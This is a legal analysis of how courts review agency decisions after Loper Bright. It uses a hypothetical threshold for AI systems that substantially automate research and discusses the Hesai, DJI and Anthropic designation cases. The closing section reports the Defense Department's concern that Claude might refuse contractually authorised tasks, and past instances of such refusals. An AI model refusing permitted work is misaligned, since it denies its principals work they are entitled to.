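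Desai expects judges to keep applying to agencies the test that *Lakeridge* applied to trial courts, which is who is better placed to decide. In most cases he would favour the agency, because it has scientists and specialist lawyers, while the average federal trial judge has scores or hundreds of other cases. Dalmat, a lawyer at the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, predicts that parties will fight over whether to call a question factual or legal. He wants courts to defer to the federal labour board, so he has a stake in his optimism about deference, but his prediction of these disputes is probably right.

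In *Guerrero-Lasprilla*, the Supreme Court majority mentioned agency decisions alongside those of trial and bankruptcy courts when it described the method, and in *Bufkin* the Court applied the method to an agency's decision. But Congress had told the specialised court in *Bufkin* how to review the Department's factual and legal conclusions. Under the APA, judges must first decide how far, if at all, section 706 lets them defer to an agency's application of law. They still disagree about how much of *Gray v. Powell* and *Hearst*, two deferential decisions from the 1940s, survives.

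### The first designation

If judges do use the method, the developer has a good case for de novo review of the first designation. Suppose the agency designates a system that runs experiments but leaves the choice of topics to people. The court would have to decide whether a system can "substantially automate" research without choosing the topics. Its answer would apply to every laboratory, so the court would be developing the kind of principle that calls for de novo review under *Lakeridge*.

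The developer can also argue that the capability threshold needs more legal interpretation than "arm's length" did. U.S. Bank had argued that the test for insiders was so general that courts would have to work out its details as they applied it. The Court disagreed because everyone already knew what an arm's-length deal was. "Substantially automates AI research" has no such familiar meaning, so the first court to apply it would have to explain the phrase before turning to the evidence.

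In response, the agency would describe the work its staff did. They may have run the system hundreds of times on dozens of tasks, excluded runs in which a server crashed, reconciled their scores with another laboratory's, and decided how much a strong result in coding should offset a weak one in experimental design. A judge who repeated that work would learn a lot about one system, which its developer may replace within months, but her conclusion would be of little use in the next case, where the model, tools and tests would all be different.

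Developers would cite *Pierce v. Underwood* for its reading of "substantially", but the case also gives the agency some support. The Court interpreted the word itself, yet held that appeals courts should defer to a trial judge's decision on whether the government's position was "substantially justified", partly because such decisions depend on too many particular facts to produce a useful rule. In *Lakeridge*, Kagan quoted the phrase from *Pierce* about facts that resist generalisation.

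Both descriptions of the first designation can be accurate, because in one document the agency took a position on what the threshold covers and evaluated a particular system. The legal work dominates if the only real dispute is about which research topics the threshold covers, even if the agency ran many tests. But if the developer accepts the agency's position on topics and says that the system performed badly on experimental design, the factual work dominates, even though no court has considered the statute before.

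### The sixth designation

Legal work should become less important as courts decide more cases. Justice Kennedy made a similar point in his concurrence in *Lakeridge*, where he wrote that courts still needed to elaborate the principles of the law on insiders. By the sixth designation, judges might have held that engineering counts as research, that people may choose the topics, and that a run does not count if a researcher gave the system a hint. A developer that accepted those rulings could dispute little except the evidence, and its case would look like what Kagan called a "garden-variety" decision, which appeals courts should not redo.

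But courts normally choose a standard of review for a type of question and then keep it. The Supreme Court did not make an exception in *Urias-Orellana* for the first asylum case to involve a new kind of threat. If a court deferred on everything in the first AI case because the record was long and technical, it might have to defer in later cases too, before anyone had worked out what the threshold covers. It would be safer for the first court to rule on each legal issue separately and state which standard it applied to each.

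AI may also change too quickly for courts to run out of legal questions. After five cases about single models, the agency might designate hundreds of copies that divide up a project none of them could complete alone. Whether to assess the copies separately or together would be a new question about the meaning of "system", so the court should decide it de novo.

Deference can also produce inconsistent results. If two systems each do about 40 percent of the labour, the agency might designate one and clear the other, and a court could find each decision reasonable on its own. Kagan left appeals courts free to refine the arm's-length test if lower courts began to apply it inconsistently. A judge reviewing the AI agency could similarly define "substantially" more precisely. The judge could also hold that the agency acted arbitrarily if it gave no reason for treating similar systems differently.

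### Splitting the question

These difficulties are a reason not to classify the whole designation as law or fact. Courts often divide the work instead. In a negligence trial, Desai notes, the jury decides whether the defendant acted reasonably, within limits the judge sets. He also describes *Pacific Gas & Electric v. FERC* (2024), in which the D.C. Circuit rejected an energy regulator's reading of a statute and then sent the case back for the regulator to apply the statute's language to a complicated pricing document.

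Suppose the agency has run a system 400 times. The system completed 220 runs unaided and 100 after one hint from a researcher, and it failed the other 80. Its success rate is 55 percent if runs with hints do not count and 80 percent if they do. The judge should decide whether a system "automates" a task that it finishes after a hint, because that question is about the statute and would arise in every case. She should defer to the agency's reading of the logs on whether a particular message from a researcher was a hint or merely told the system that a server had restarted.

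To tell which parts to decide for herself, the judge could ask whether her answer would help resolve a case about a different system with different logs. This is only a rough guide, since lawyers can make almost any dispute sound general. For example, a developer might describe its own system as if it were a category, asking whether "a system that completes 55 percent of research tasks unaided" meets the threshold. An answer would help other developers somewhat, but much less than the ruling on hints, because another system's 55 percent might come from much easier tasks.

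*Urias-Orellana* shows what a party can lose by not splitting a mixed question into its legal and factual parts. The requirement that death threats cause significant actual suffering or harm was not in the statute. A court had developed it to explain what persecution means, which is the kind of legal work *Lakeridge* describes. Urias-Orellana did not challenge the requirement but argued only that he had met it, and the Supreme Court noted that it was therefore considering only how the agency had applied it. The government agreed that courts decide purely legal questions about the persecution standard de novo, so if he had challenged the requirement, a court would have had to decide the point for itself, though he might still have lost. A developer should likewise look for such rules in the agency's reasoning, such as a rule that hints do not matter, and challenge them before it challenges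 the scores.

Splitting the question still leaves part of it mixed. After the judge has ruled on hints, topics and engineering, someone must decide whether 55 percent unaided success on these tasks amounts to a large part of the labour. Most of the legal work is done by then, and the remaining judgment is largely about how hard the tasks were and how well they represent a laboratory's work. Under the method in *Lakeridge*, that favours deference. The agency would have a weaker claim to deference if its only explanation were that 55 is more than half, because a judge can do that arithmetic herself, and whether half is the right line depends on what "substantially" means.

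## Whether agencies still get deference when they apply a statutory term

If a judge has ruled on hints, topics and engineering, the only remaining question is whether 55 percent unaided success amounts to a large part of the labour of AI research. In the 1940s the Supreme Court would probably have left that question to the agency, as it did with similar questions in *Gray v. Powell* (1941) and *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944). Lawyers disagree about whether judges may still do so after *Loper Bright*.

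### Coal producers and newspaper sellers

The Bituminous Coal Act of 1937 regulated coal sales but exempted coal that the producer itself consumed. The Seaboard Air Line Railway, which burned coal in its engines, wanted the exemption. It had leased coal land, including the mineral rights, and paid the landowner a royalty on each ton. The landowner leased the mining equipment to a contractor Seaboard had chosen. The contractor dug the coal, bore the risks of running the mine, and delivered the whole output to Seaboard at a fixed price. The federal Coal Commission held a hearing and decided that Seaboard was not the "producer".

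Nobody disputed these facts. *The Gray Area* (Stephenson, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court upheld the Commission without defining "producer". A company plainly produces coal if it digs the coal from its own land with its own employees, and plainly does not if it buys the coal from an unconnected seller. The Court thought that classifying arrangements between these two "calls for the expert, experienced judgment of those familiar with the industry", and it would not overturn the Commission's answer if that answer was sensible.

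Seaboard also made an argument about a different word in the Act. It argued that it owned the coal from the moment the contractor dug it up, so nobody had sold it any coal and the Act did not apply. The Court rejected this argument too, but it read the Act for itself and did not mention deference.

*Hearst* followed the same pattern. Street vendors who sold a publisher's newspapers in Los Angeles wanted to form a union, which federal law allowed only "employees" to do. The publisher called them independent contractors and refused to bargain. When the National Labor Relations Board ruled for the vendors, the publisher argued in court that Congress had used "employee" in its common-law sense. The Supreme Court considered that argument independently and rejected it. It then declined to write its own definition, because Congress had given that task primarily to the Board. Courts, it said, should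 accept the Board's decision if it had support in the record and "a reasonable basis in law".

An AI agency would like judges to use this method. The court would decide whether a system can count as "automating" research when people choose the topics, because that question resembles the publisher's common-law argument. Whether 55 percent is enough would be left to the agency, within reason, since it resembles the decision that these particular vendors were employees.

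The Court deferred in similar cases over several decades. In 1904 it let the Postmaster General decide whether a series of publications was a "periodical" that qualified for cheap postage, although the Post Office had taken a different view for the previous sixteen years. In 1946 it let an agency decide whether a labour dispute was still in "active progress", which disqualified the workers from unemployment benefits. But Congress disliked the result in *Hearst*, and in 1947 it excluded independent contractors from the definition of "employee". A developer might cite that change as a warning about deference, although Congress did not tell judges to decide every application themselves.

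### Decisions of the 1940s without deference

The Court did not always defer in these years. In *Davies Warehouse v. Bowles* (1944), the wartime price-control case, it decided for itself whether a warehouse was a "public utility", although the official in charge had already decided how the term applied to that business. In *Social Security Board v. Nierotko* (1946), it held that back pay won by an unlawfully fired worker was wages, although the Board had refused to count it as wages towards his pension.

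*Packard Motor Car Co. v. NLRB* (1947) looks even more like *Hearst*. The question was whether factory foremen were "employees" who could unionise. The company pointed out that Congress had defined "employer" to include anyone acting in an employer's interest, as foremen do. The Court called the issue a "naked question of law" and decided it without deferring to the Board.

Stephenson thinks most of these cases fit with *Gray* and *Hearst*. Packard wanted a rule that would exclude every foreman, much as the Hearst company wanted one that would exclude every independent contractor, and the Court decided both questions itself. It then deferred to the Board on whether Packard's foremen formed a suitable bargaining unit. In *Davies*, the official had ruled without a hearing, whereas the agencies in *Gray* and *Hearst* had held hearings and made binding decisions. Stephenson counts *Nierotko*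 as a case where the agency's position was too unreasonable to survive even deferential review.

This account is plausible, but partly a reconstruction. Stephenson concedes that the Justices never set out the doctrine systematically, and the reason the Court gave in *Davies* was that the official's view had not yet settled into a consistent practice. Kenneth Culp Davis, who wrote the leading treatise of the period, suggested that the Court tended to cite *Gray* when it was unsure of the answer, and not when it strongly agreed or disagreed with the agency. If he was right, a developer in 1950 would have had to guess what the judges thought of its case before it could predict the standard of review.

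### What Loper Bright said about them

The U.S. Supreme Court discussed both cases in *Loper Bright* because they did not fit Chief Justice Roberts's account that courts before 1946 decided questions of law for themselves. He acknowledged that the Court had "on occasion" deferred when an agency applied a broad term to specific facts, but wrote that such review was "cabined to factbound determinations" and that the Court had been "far from consistent" in deferring even on those. Two years after *Hearst*, he wrote, Congress enacted "the opposite rule" in the APA.

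These remarks are hard to reconcile. If the Court approved of deference within the limits of *Gray* and *Hearst*, an AI agency can argue that its designation falls within them. If the APA contains the opposite rule, the agency cannot claim deference at all. The Court did not say which reading is correct. It also described both cases as deferential in the main text, but wrote in a footnote that *Hearst* called only for "appropriate weight" and not "outright deference".

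It is also unclear what "factbound" means. Roberts explained that the Court in *Hearst* thought a different approach should apply where applying a term was "sufficiently intertwined with the agency's factfinding". A developer would reply that applying the term isn't intertwined with factfinding if both sides accept the test logs. But the parties in *Gray* did not dispute the facts either. If *Gray* is an example of a factbound determination, the word must mean that the answer depends heavily on the details of one case, such as who bore the risk of running Seaboard's mine. In that sense, it is factbound whether a system's mixed record in coding, experiments and choosing topics counts as substantial automation.

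The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it sounds. To support it, Roberts quoted Davis and another scholar, Bernard Schwartz, who wrote in 1955 that an "embarrassingly large number" of decisions did not follow *Gray*. But Stephenson found that Schwartz, in the next passage of his article, explains why the vast majority of those decisions are not really inconsistent with *Gray*. Davis had more doubts, but in most of the cases that troubled him, the agency won anyway and the Court just hadn't mentioned deference.

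Courts also kept deferring after Congress passed the APA. *O'Leary v. Brown-Pacific-Maxon* (1951) concerned a government contractor's employee on Guam who drowned while trying to rescue two men from a reef. His mother could receive compensation only if he had died in the course of his employment. The Supreme Court said that the APA governed its review and upheld the award because substantial evidence supported it, without suggesting that judges had to decide the matter afresh. The Justices probably would not have done this if everyone understood that Congress had abolished *Gray* five years earlier. The developer's best reply is that the Court called the question one of fact, so *O'Leary* may show only that the Court used the word "fact" loosely.

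In her dissent from Roberts's opinion, Justice Kagan wrote that she would be glad if the majority meant to allow deference whenever law and facts are entangled. But she suspected that it didn't, because that would preserve *Chevron* for much of what it had covered. Her suspicion isn't binding, but it gives developers a respectable argument that the majority understood the consequences and intended more than a small change.

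### Stephenson's division between lines and abstract questions

Stephenson, a law professor at Harvard, wants courts to revive *Gray* within the framework of *Loper Bright*. He starts from Roberts's concession that the best reading of a statute is sometimes that Congress delegated discretion to an agency, and that it can do so implicitly. If Congress gives an agency the power to make a binding decision, and the agency cannot make that decision without applying an imprecise term to particular cases, Stephenson argues that judges should presume the agency may also draw the necessary lines, within reason. He does not want judges to defer on abstract questions, which usually involve a choice between distinct alternatives, because they can answer those by analysing the statute's text and structure.

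One of his examples is much like the example threshold. Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act, the government may permit activities that harass "small numbers" of whales and other protected animals without killing them. Less than 1 percent of a species is clearly a small number, and more than half clearly isn't. Nothing in the statute shows whether 5, 15 or 18.3 percent is small, so he would let the agency choose. But he thinks a judge might have to decide whether "small" refers to a percentage or to an absolute number of animals.

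Applied to "substantially automates AI research", his approach would probably divide the work as follows:

- The court decides whether "AI research" includes engineering, because the word either covers that work or doesn't.
- The court decides whether "substantially" measures the share of labour or the pace of progress, as it would decide how to measure a small number of whales.
- The court decides whether human supervision always prevents a system from automating research. Stephenson treats it as a legal question whether a single factor settles the classification.
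- The agency decides how much weight to give strong results in coding and weak results in choosing topics, unless it gives a required factor almost no weight.
- The agency decides whether 40 percent of the labour is enough, but it could not reasonably say that 2 percent is.

The presumption applies only if the agency reached its decision through a fairly formal process, such as a hearing or a rulemaking with public comment. If it designated a system by letter after a few private meetings, its view of "substantially" would get only Skidmore weight. Stephenson would also make an exception for a classification so important that Congress must have had its own view of the answer. He describes this exception as narrow, but a developer might invoke it if a designation would stop most of the work at one of the world's largest companies.

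Critics can call this *Chevron* under another name. The Sixth Circuit took roughly that view in *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland* (2024), which concerned the same "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" standard as *Wilkinson*. The immigration authorities asked for deference because the phrase is broad. The court refused, reasoning that *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron* and "didn't quietly reinstitute it". It held that broad wording does not entitle an agency to deference unless Congress adds words that expressly give the agency a judgment to make.

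Stephenson replies that courts deferred to agencies on every kind of ambiguity under *Chevron*, but under *Gray* they defer only on the borderline cases of a category. This seems right in principle. On his test, judges would apparently have decided both *Chevron* and *Loper Bright* without deference, since a "source" was either a whole plant or a piece of equipment, and the herring boats either had to pay for their observers or did not. But agencies could often make a choice between alternatives look like a question of degree. Instead of saying that supervised work counts as automation, the AI agency could say that it considered how much supervision was too much for the work to count. Judges would have to watch for this, and Stephenson accepts that some cases will be hard to classify.

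It is harder to show that vague words are evidence of delegation at all. Roberts wrote that many or perhaps most statutory ambiguities may be unintentional. Congress may have written "substantially" because it could not agree on a number, without considering who would supply one. Stephenson answers that the kind of imprecision *Gray* covers is better evidence of intent to delegate than ambiguity in general. A legislator who votes for "substantially" in a statute that has an agency designate systems can foresee that the agency will have to decide how much is enough. Stephenson adds that judges lack the ability to second-guess these decisions.

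That last argument does not fully support his conclusion. He explains the Skidmore case by saying that the official who ran the wage law could not issue binding decisions, so courts had to decide for themselves which workers the law covered. Courts did this for years under terms about as vague as "employee", so judges can evidently apply such terms when no agency has that job. The case for deference is therefore stronger if it rests on Congress's decision to give the agency the power to designate systems than on judges' lack of skill.

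### Other routes to deference, and the case against it

Bressman would reach a similar result without presuming a delegation. She asks whether a judge who answered the question would be making policy. One phrase she discusses is close to the example threshold. Under federal tobacco law, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a new product is "substantially equivalent" to one already subject to regulation. The agency's lawyers interpret the phrase, but its physicians, statisticians and scientists contribute most of the answer, so she calls it a mixed question of law and policy. The comparison helps an AI agency, though not completely, because "substantially automates" doesn't identify anything to compare a system with, as the tobacco law does for a new product.

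Bressman and Stephenson could disagree about whether the agency or the court decides a case. The labour board held in 2000 that graduate students who work for their university are "employees", and reversed itself in 2004. Bressman would leave the question to the board, because the answer depends on the board's experience and on facts it has found. Under Stephenson's method a judge might decide it, since whether being a student disqualifies someone from being an employee seems very similar to whether being a foreman does. The corresponding AI question is whether a system that works only under supervision can ever automate research. An agency that had spent a year studying supervision in laboratories would prefer Bressman's approach, and the developer would prefer Stephenson's.

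A developer could argue against Bressman that section 706 assigns questions of law to courts, however much science they involve. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the idea that a technical ambiguity passes to the agency merely because it is technical. Bressman responds that telling judges to find either the best meaning or a delegation to the agency only restates the problem. Judges can find a single best meaning for almost any term if they work hard enough, so they still need a way to recognise the cases Congress left to the agency.

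Desai expects judges to ask whether the court or the agency is better placed to answer, and usually to favour the agency. But Roberts claimed that courts, not agencies, have special skill in resolving statutory ambiguities. That claim is convincing for the meaning of "AI research", but less so for whether a particular set of tests represents a laboratory's work. Desai's approach therefore seems safest for judgments that depend on the tests. It is weaker if the parties accept the tests and disagree only about how much automation is substantial.

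Mulvey and Pepson emphasize independent judgment about what a statute means, although they accept that what goes into a particular environmental report is mostly up to the agency. If a judge applied that approach at every step of an AI case, she would decide for herself whether 40 percent is substantial.

Kagan's objection about words of degree applies here, because further study of the text may not show whether 40 percent is a large degree. A defender of independent judgment could answer that someone other than the agency should decide how far its power extends. Otherwise the agency could extend that power a little with each designation, and each step would look reasonable compared with the one before.

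The Supreme Court could have settled part of this question in *Urias-Orellana* in March 2026, a few weeks after Stephenson's article appeared, but it relied on the immigration statute rather than the APA. Its most useful guidance under the APA comes from environmental law.

### A dam and a railway

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency proposing a major project must first write a "detailed" statement of its environmental effects if they would be significant. Regulations required the agency to supplement the statement if significant new information appeared later. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam on Elk Creek in Oregon. Two state biologists had written a memorandum suggesting that the dam would harm downstream fish more than the Corps had predicted, and a federal soil survey suggested that it would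 make the water muddier. The Corps had experts examine the new material, concluded that it was not significant, and did not write another supplement.

Environmental groups argued that whether the information was significant was a question of law, or at least a mixed question that deserved closer review. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Stevens wrote that the parties disagreed about whether the biologists were right and whether the Corps had examined their work properly. These were technical questions of fact, and the meaning of "significant" was not really in dispute. The Court applied arbitrary-and-capricious review and upheld the Corps's decision, but added that judges must look carefully at the record and satisfy themselves that the agency made a reasoned decision.

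An agency regulating AI could rely on *Marsh* if a developer produced a late study finding that the test tasks were unrepresentative and the agency's experts rejected it. The developer could not turn that dispute into a legal one by pointing to the word "substantially" in the statute. But Justice Stevens also said that the case did not require the Court to apply a legal standard to settled facts. *Marsh* would therefore help the agency little if the developer accepted every test result and argued only that the results fell short of the threshold.

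*Seven County* comes closer to that situation. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, and its environmental report was more than 3,600 pages long. As Stephenson notes, anyone could read the report to see what it contained. The parties mostly disputed whether the Board had sufficiently considered oil wells and refineries beyond the railway. Kavanaugh called the meaning of "detailed" a question of law for the court, but called the choice of details for a particular report a question of fact. He also told courts to defer to an agency's decision about how far to trace indirect effects, so long as the agency drew a reasonable and "manageable line".

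Stephenson agrees with the result but finds the label confusing, because deciding whether undisputed contents satisfy a statutory word means applying law to fact. He thinks Kavanaugh was really doing what the Court did in *Gray*. Some effects clearly come from the railway and others from separate projects, and the agency decides about those in between. Congress had not expressly given agencies that judgment, so the decision seems to undermine the Sixth Circuit's position in *Moctezuma-Reyes*. But Kavanaugh did not cite *Gray* or *Hearst*, and he was writing only about environmental reports.

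### Whether "substantially" is like "detailed"

The agency can argue from these cases that "substantially", like "significant" and "detailed", requires someone to decide how much is enough. The Supreme Court has let agencies decide that for "significant" and "detailed". On this argument, if a judge defines "substantially" as a large part of the labour, the agency should be able to decide whether 40 percent is large, just as the Board could decide whether its account of distant refineries was detailed enough.

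The developer will answer that the Board was deciding how to write its own report. If it wrote too little, it would have failed to inform itself and the public, but it would not have gained power over anyone. By contrast, an agency that gives "substantially" a broad reading brings more companies under its authority. The Court gave this distinction some support in *Seven County* when it noted that the environmental law is purely procedural and does not limit what an agency may ultimately decide. Stephenson doubts that this explains the deference, because judges usually defer less when deciding whether an agency followed a required procedure.

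The older cases don't fit the distinction either. The Coal Commission's view of "producer" determined whether Seaboard's coal was subject to federal regulation, and the labour board's view of "employee" determined whether a newspaper company had to bargain. Both agencies were deciding how far their power over private businesses extended, and the Court deferred to both. The agency can therefore cite recent decisions about words that govern its own reports and old ones about words that govern other people, but no recent decision in which the Supreme Court, applying only the APA, deferred on a word that brings a private company under regulation.

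The Justices have disagreed about whether such words deserve separate treatment. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that questions about an agency's jurisdiction are not really different from other questions about its statute, since an agency that goes too far on either exceeds its authority. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that a court must first decide for itself whether Congress gave the agency power over the matter. *City of Arlington* was a *Chevron* case, so its result no longer protects agencies. Roberts wrote *Loper Bright* eleven years later, and his view now probably has more support on the Court than Scalia's.

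Even so, Roberts's 2013 position does not require judges to decide everything about a designation. A judge could hold that Congress gave the agency power to designate AI systems, settle the alternatives in the definition herself, and still find that Congress left the agency to decide what counts as a large part of the labour. This seems the most defensible way to combine *Loper Bright* with *Seven County*, though it would probably not satisfy a judge who thinks every step of deciding whom an agency may regulate is a question of law.

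The choice of approach matters only in a narrow range of cases. If a system does 90 percent of the labour, the agency should win under any of these approaches, and if it does 2 percent, the agency should lose. At 40 percent, a judge might think the agency was wrong but not unreasonable, in which case she would uphold the designation under *Gray* and set it aside under de novo review. If Davis was right about the 1940s, many judges will be less sure of their own answer, and they are the most likely to cite *Gray*.

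## How courts have reviewed designations since 2024

Lower courts have cited *Loper Bright* hundreds of times, and in a few recent cases they have reviewed Defense Department decisions that a technology company met a statutory definition. Those cases are the closest precedents for designating an AI system. There are no rulings yet on the example threshold, a system that does 40 percent of the labour, because no federal statute appears to contain it.

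### The first six months

Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, studied decisions that cited the case between 28 June and 27 December 2024. She included all those from state courts (28), the Supreme Court (10) and federal appeals courts (111). From federal trial courts, she included only the 121 decisions that the legal database Westlaw classified as examining, discussing or declining to extend *Loper Bright*, and left out roughly 150 that did little more than mention it.

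Lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84 percent of the time, but upheld other agency actions more than 60 percent of the time. An AI agency might take both kinds of action, issuing a new rule to define "substantially" and an individual order to designate one system. On these numbers, the agency would do better to skip the rule and define the word in its first order, although that would weaken its claim to Skidmore weight.

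The numbers only weakly support that advice. Craig thinks courts would have overturned many of the rules even under *Chevron*. Several courts reviewed the same Education Department rule on gender identity, and a few rules that attract many lawsuits can make up a large share of the decisions counted. The sample also leaves out any case in which nobody cited *Loper Bright*, such as a dispute only about test results. An agency that misread its statute and one that failed to explain its decision both count as losing, so a win rate cannot show which standard of review decided a case.

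Craig also found that lower courts already disagreed about *Skidmore* weight and about *Auer* deference, under which courts may accept an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation. *Auer* matters if the AI agency defines "substantially" by regulation and the parties then dispute its meaning. State courts mostly followed their own states' traditions on deference. The Hawai'i Supreme Court condemned *Loper Bright*, while courts in states that already refused to defer to agencies tended to approve of it.

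### Lidar and the enterprise zone

Each year the Defense Department must list the "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. A listed company cannot contract with the Department and loses access to some other federal money. Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law defines the term to include a company identified as a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology between its armed forces and its civilian industry. The section lists eight kinds of contributor, including companies that hold military production licences, advertise on military procurement platforms, or reside in a "military-civil fusion enterprise zone".

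Hesai, a Shanghai company that makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, sued the U.S. Department of Defense over its listing and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in July 2025 (*Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense*). The court first interpreted "military-civil fusion enterprise zone". The Department had used dictionaries to define the term as territory that the Chinese government sets up to advance military-civil fusion through economic activity. Hesai proposed no other definition, and the court adopted the Department's because it matched the plain meaning.

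The court then asked whether substantial evidence showed that two industrial zones, where Hesai had built or planned development centres, fit that definition. For the first, the Department relied on a five-year plan that listed military-civilian innovation as a key task. For the second, it relied on an article announcing an alliance of military and civilian firms. Hesai objected that military work took place in only one park inside the second zone, and that its own site was outside that park. The court noted that only 14 of the alliance's 24 projects were in the park, so the Department could reasonably infer that the other ten were elsewhere in the zone.

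Hesai also argued that no evidence showed that the entire first zone, which covers 93 square kilometres, served military-civil fusion. The court answered that a reasonable mind could still accept the evidence as adequate. But Hesai's objection was at least partly about law, because whether a zone qualifies when only part of its work is military would matter to every company in every such zone, and more evidence about Hesai would not settle it. By treating the objection as a dispute about evidence, the court deferred to the Department on a point that Hesai might have argued as a question of interpretation. A developer would face the same risk if it argued that a system automates only part of a laboratory's research and let the judge treat this as a complaint about the agency's tests.

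The parties' main legal dispute was over the words "to the Chinese defense industrial base". The Department argued that they added nothing, since any company in one of the eight categories automatically contributed to that base. The court rejected this reading without deferring to it, because it gave half of the provision no effect. The Department had also undermined its own argument when Hesai asked why Volvo, which had facilities in the same zones, was not on the list. It replied that a company in a zone might still not contribute to that base.

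The Department lost this point but still won the case. Its first decision on Hesai had relied on a single category and made no separate finding of contribution. After Hesai sued, the Department withdrew that decision and immediately relisted the company under four categories, with a separate finding that Hesai contributes to the defence industrial base. The court upheld the new listing. An AI agency could do the same. If it is unsure whether "AI research" includes engineering, it can make one finding that counts engineering and another that leaves it out. If the evidence supports both findings, its decision will survive an unfavourable ruling on the term's meaning.

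At oral argument in Hesai's appeal, the judges raised serious questions about the Defense Department's broad view of who is a contributor (Foretek, 2026, *Judges Scrutinize DOD's Claim Of Hesai's China Military Ties*). But in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia reversed only because the Department had not given Hesai a chance to respond before listing it again. He did not reach the arguments about the statute or the evidence.

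### Drones and a news article

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, challenged its own listing under the same definition. On 14 August, Judge Garcia (2026) decided its appeal for a unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. The opinion is the fullest ruling so far on how courts review such findings.

The Department had placed DJI in the category of companies "knowingly receiving assistance from the Government of China" through science and technology efforts initiated by China's military planning apparatus. It relied mainly on a news article. According to the article, a Chinese planning commission had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers, and such a centre "enjoys many policy benefits", including tax breaks and cash subsidies of up to 15 million yuan. DJI accepted that it had this status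 and that the status made it eligible for benefits, but it denied that the article proved it was receiving any.

Garcia reviewed this for substantial evidence and upheld the finding. He thought the Department could fairly read "enjoys" to mean that DJI was receiving the benefits, since a company would normally use a lower tax rate available to it, and the article described DJI's long history of seeking other subsidies. DJI's lawyers asserted in their brief that the company had never received anything through the programme, but this did not count as evidence.

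The standard of review probably decided this issue. A judge with no duty to defer might have wanted better proof than one article. DJI could also have argued that tax breaks open to more than a thousand companies are not "assistance" in the sense Congress meant, which is a question about the statute that the court would have answered independently. Instead, DJI challenged the evidence, on which the court deferred to the Department.

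DJI did better on whether it "contributes" to the defence industrial base. Both sides agreed that the statute requires a separate finding of contribution, so the panel assumed this without deciding it. The Department's published explanation for the finding was only a heading. The trial judge had filled the gap with arguments from the government's briefs and facts from elsewhere in the Department's report, and had concluded that DJI met the judge's own definition of contributing. Garcia held that the judge could not do this, because *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) limits courts to the agency's own reasons. That rule applied because the finding was a factual determination that only the agency could make, and the statute's list covers each entity "the Secretary determines" to be a Chinese military company. The panel sent this part of the case back to the trial court to examine the Department's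 own explanation.

So the panel treated the final step, whether DJI's activities amount to a contribution, as the Department's to decide. That favours agencies in the debate over mixed questions, although Garcia did not discuss *Gray*, *Hearst* or *Loper Bright*. It also means that if an agency skips the step, a judge cannot take it for them. If an AI agency reported that a system completed 55 percent of its tasks unaided but never explained why that is a large part of the labour, a judge could not supply the explanation from test logs elsewhere in the record.

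DJI also complained that the Department had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI believed had the same Chinese status. The panel said that an agency must explain itself when it departs from an earlier decision about a similar company, but need not investigate every similar company before acting. An agency regulating AI could therefore designate one laboratory's system before looking at its rivals' systems.

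### One company under two definitions of risk

The Anthropic litigation is closer in subject to AI regulation, but the Defense Department was not measuring the capabilities of the company's models. The Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop two contract restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because only the D.C. Circuit may review those made under the second statute, as A&O Shearman's *DOW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains.

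The two statutes define supply-chain risk in similar but not identical terms. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, it is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Under 41 U.S.C. 4713, it is the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt how it works.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the first case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), on 27 August. She ruled that Anthropic does not meet the definition and, as a separate ground, that the designation was arbitrary and capricious. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The Department's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after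 the government had deployed it. The Department later backed away from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The Department's own conduct was evidence against that belief. Days before the designation, it had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Afterwards, it kept negotiating a contract with the company and told it "we are very close here".

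The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas's majority opinion, which held that the second definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". This interpretation of the statute removed the need to show hostile intent. The majority then found "ample support" for the Department's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Department considered necessary and contractually authorised.

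Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) recounts that in this case too, the government had abandoned its claim about access after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems.

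The majority deferred on the facts, but its reading of the statute probably mattered more to the outcome. Anthropic openly admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. If honest restrictions count as manipulation, the company had conceded much of what the Department needed to prove. Judge Henderson dissented on this point. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Under her reading, the evidence that the majority found ample would have been largely irrelevant.

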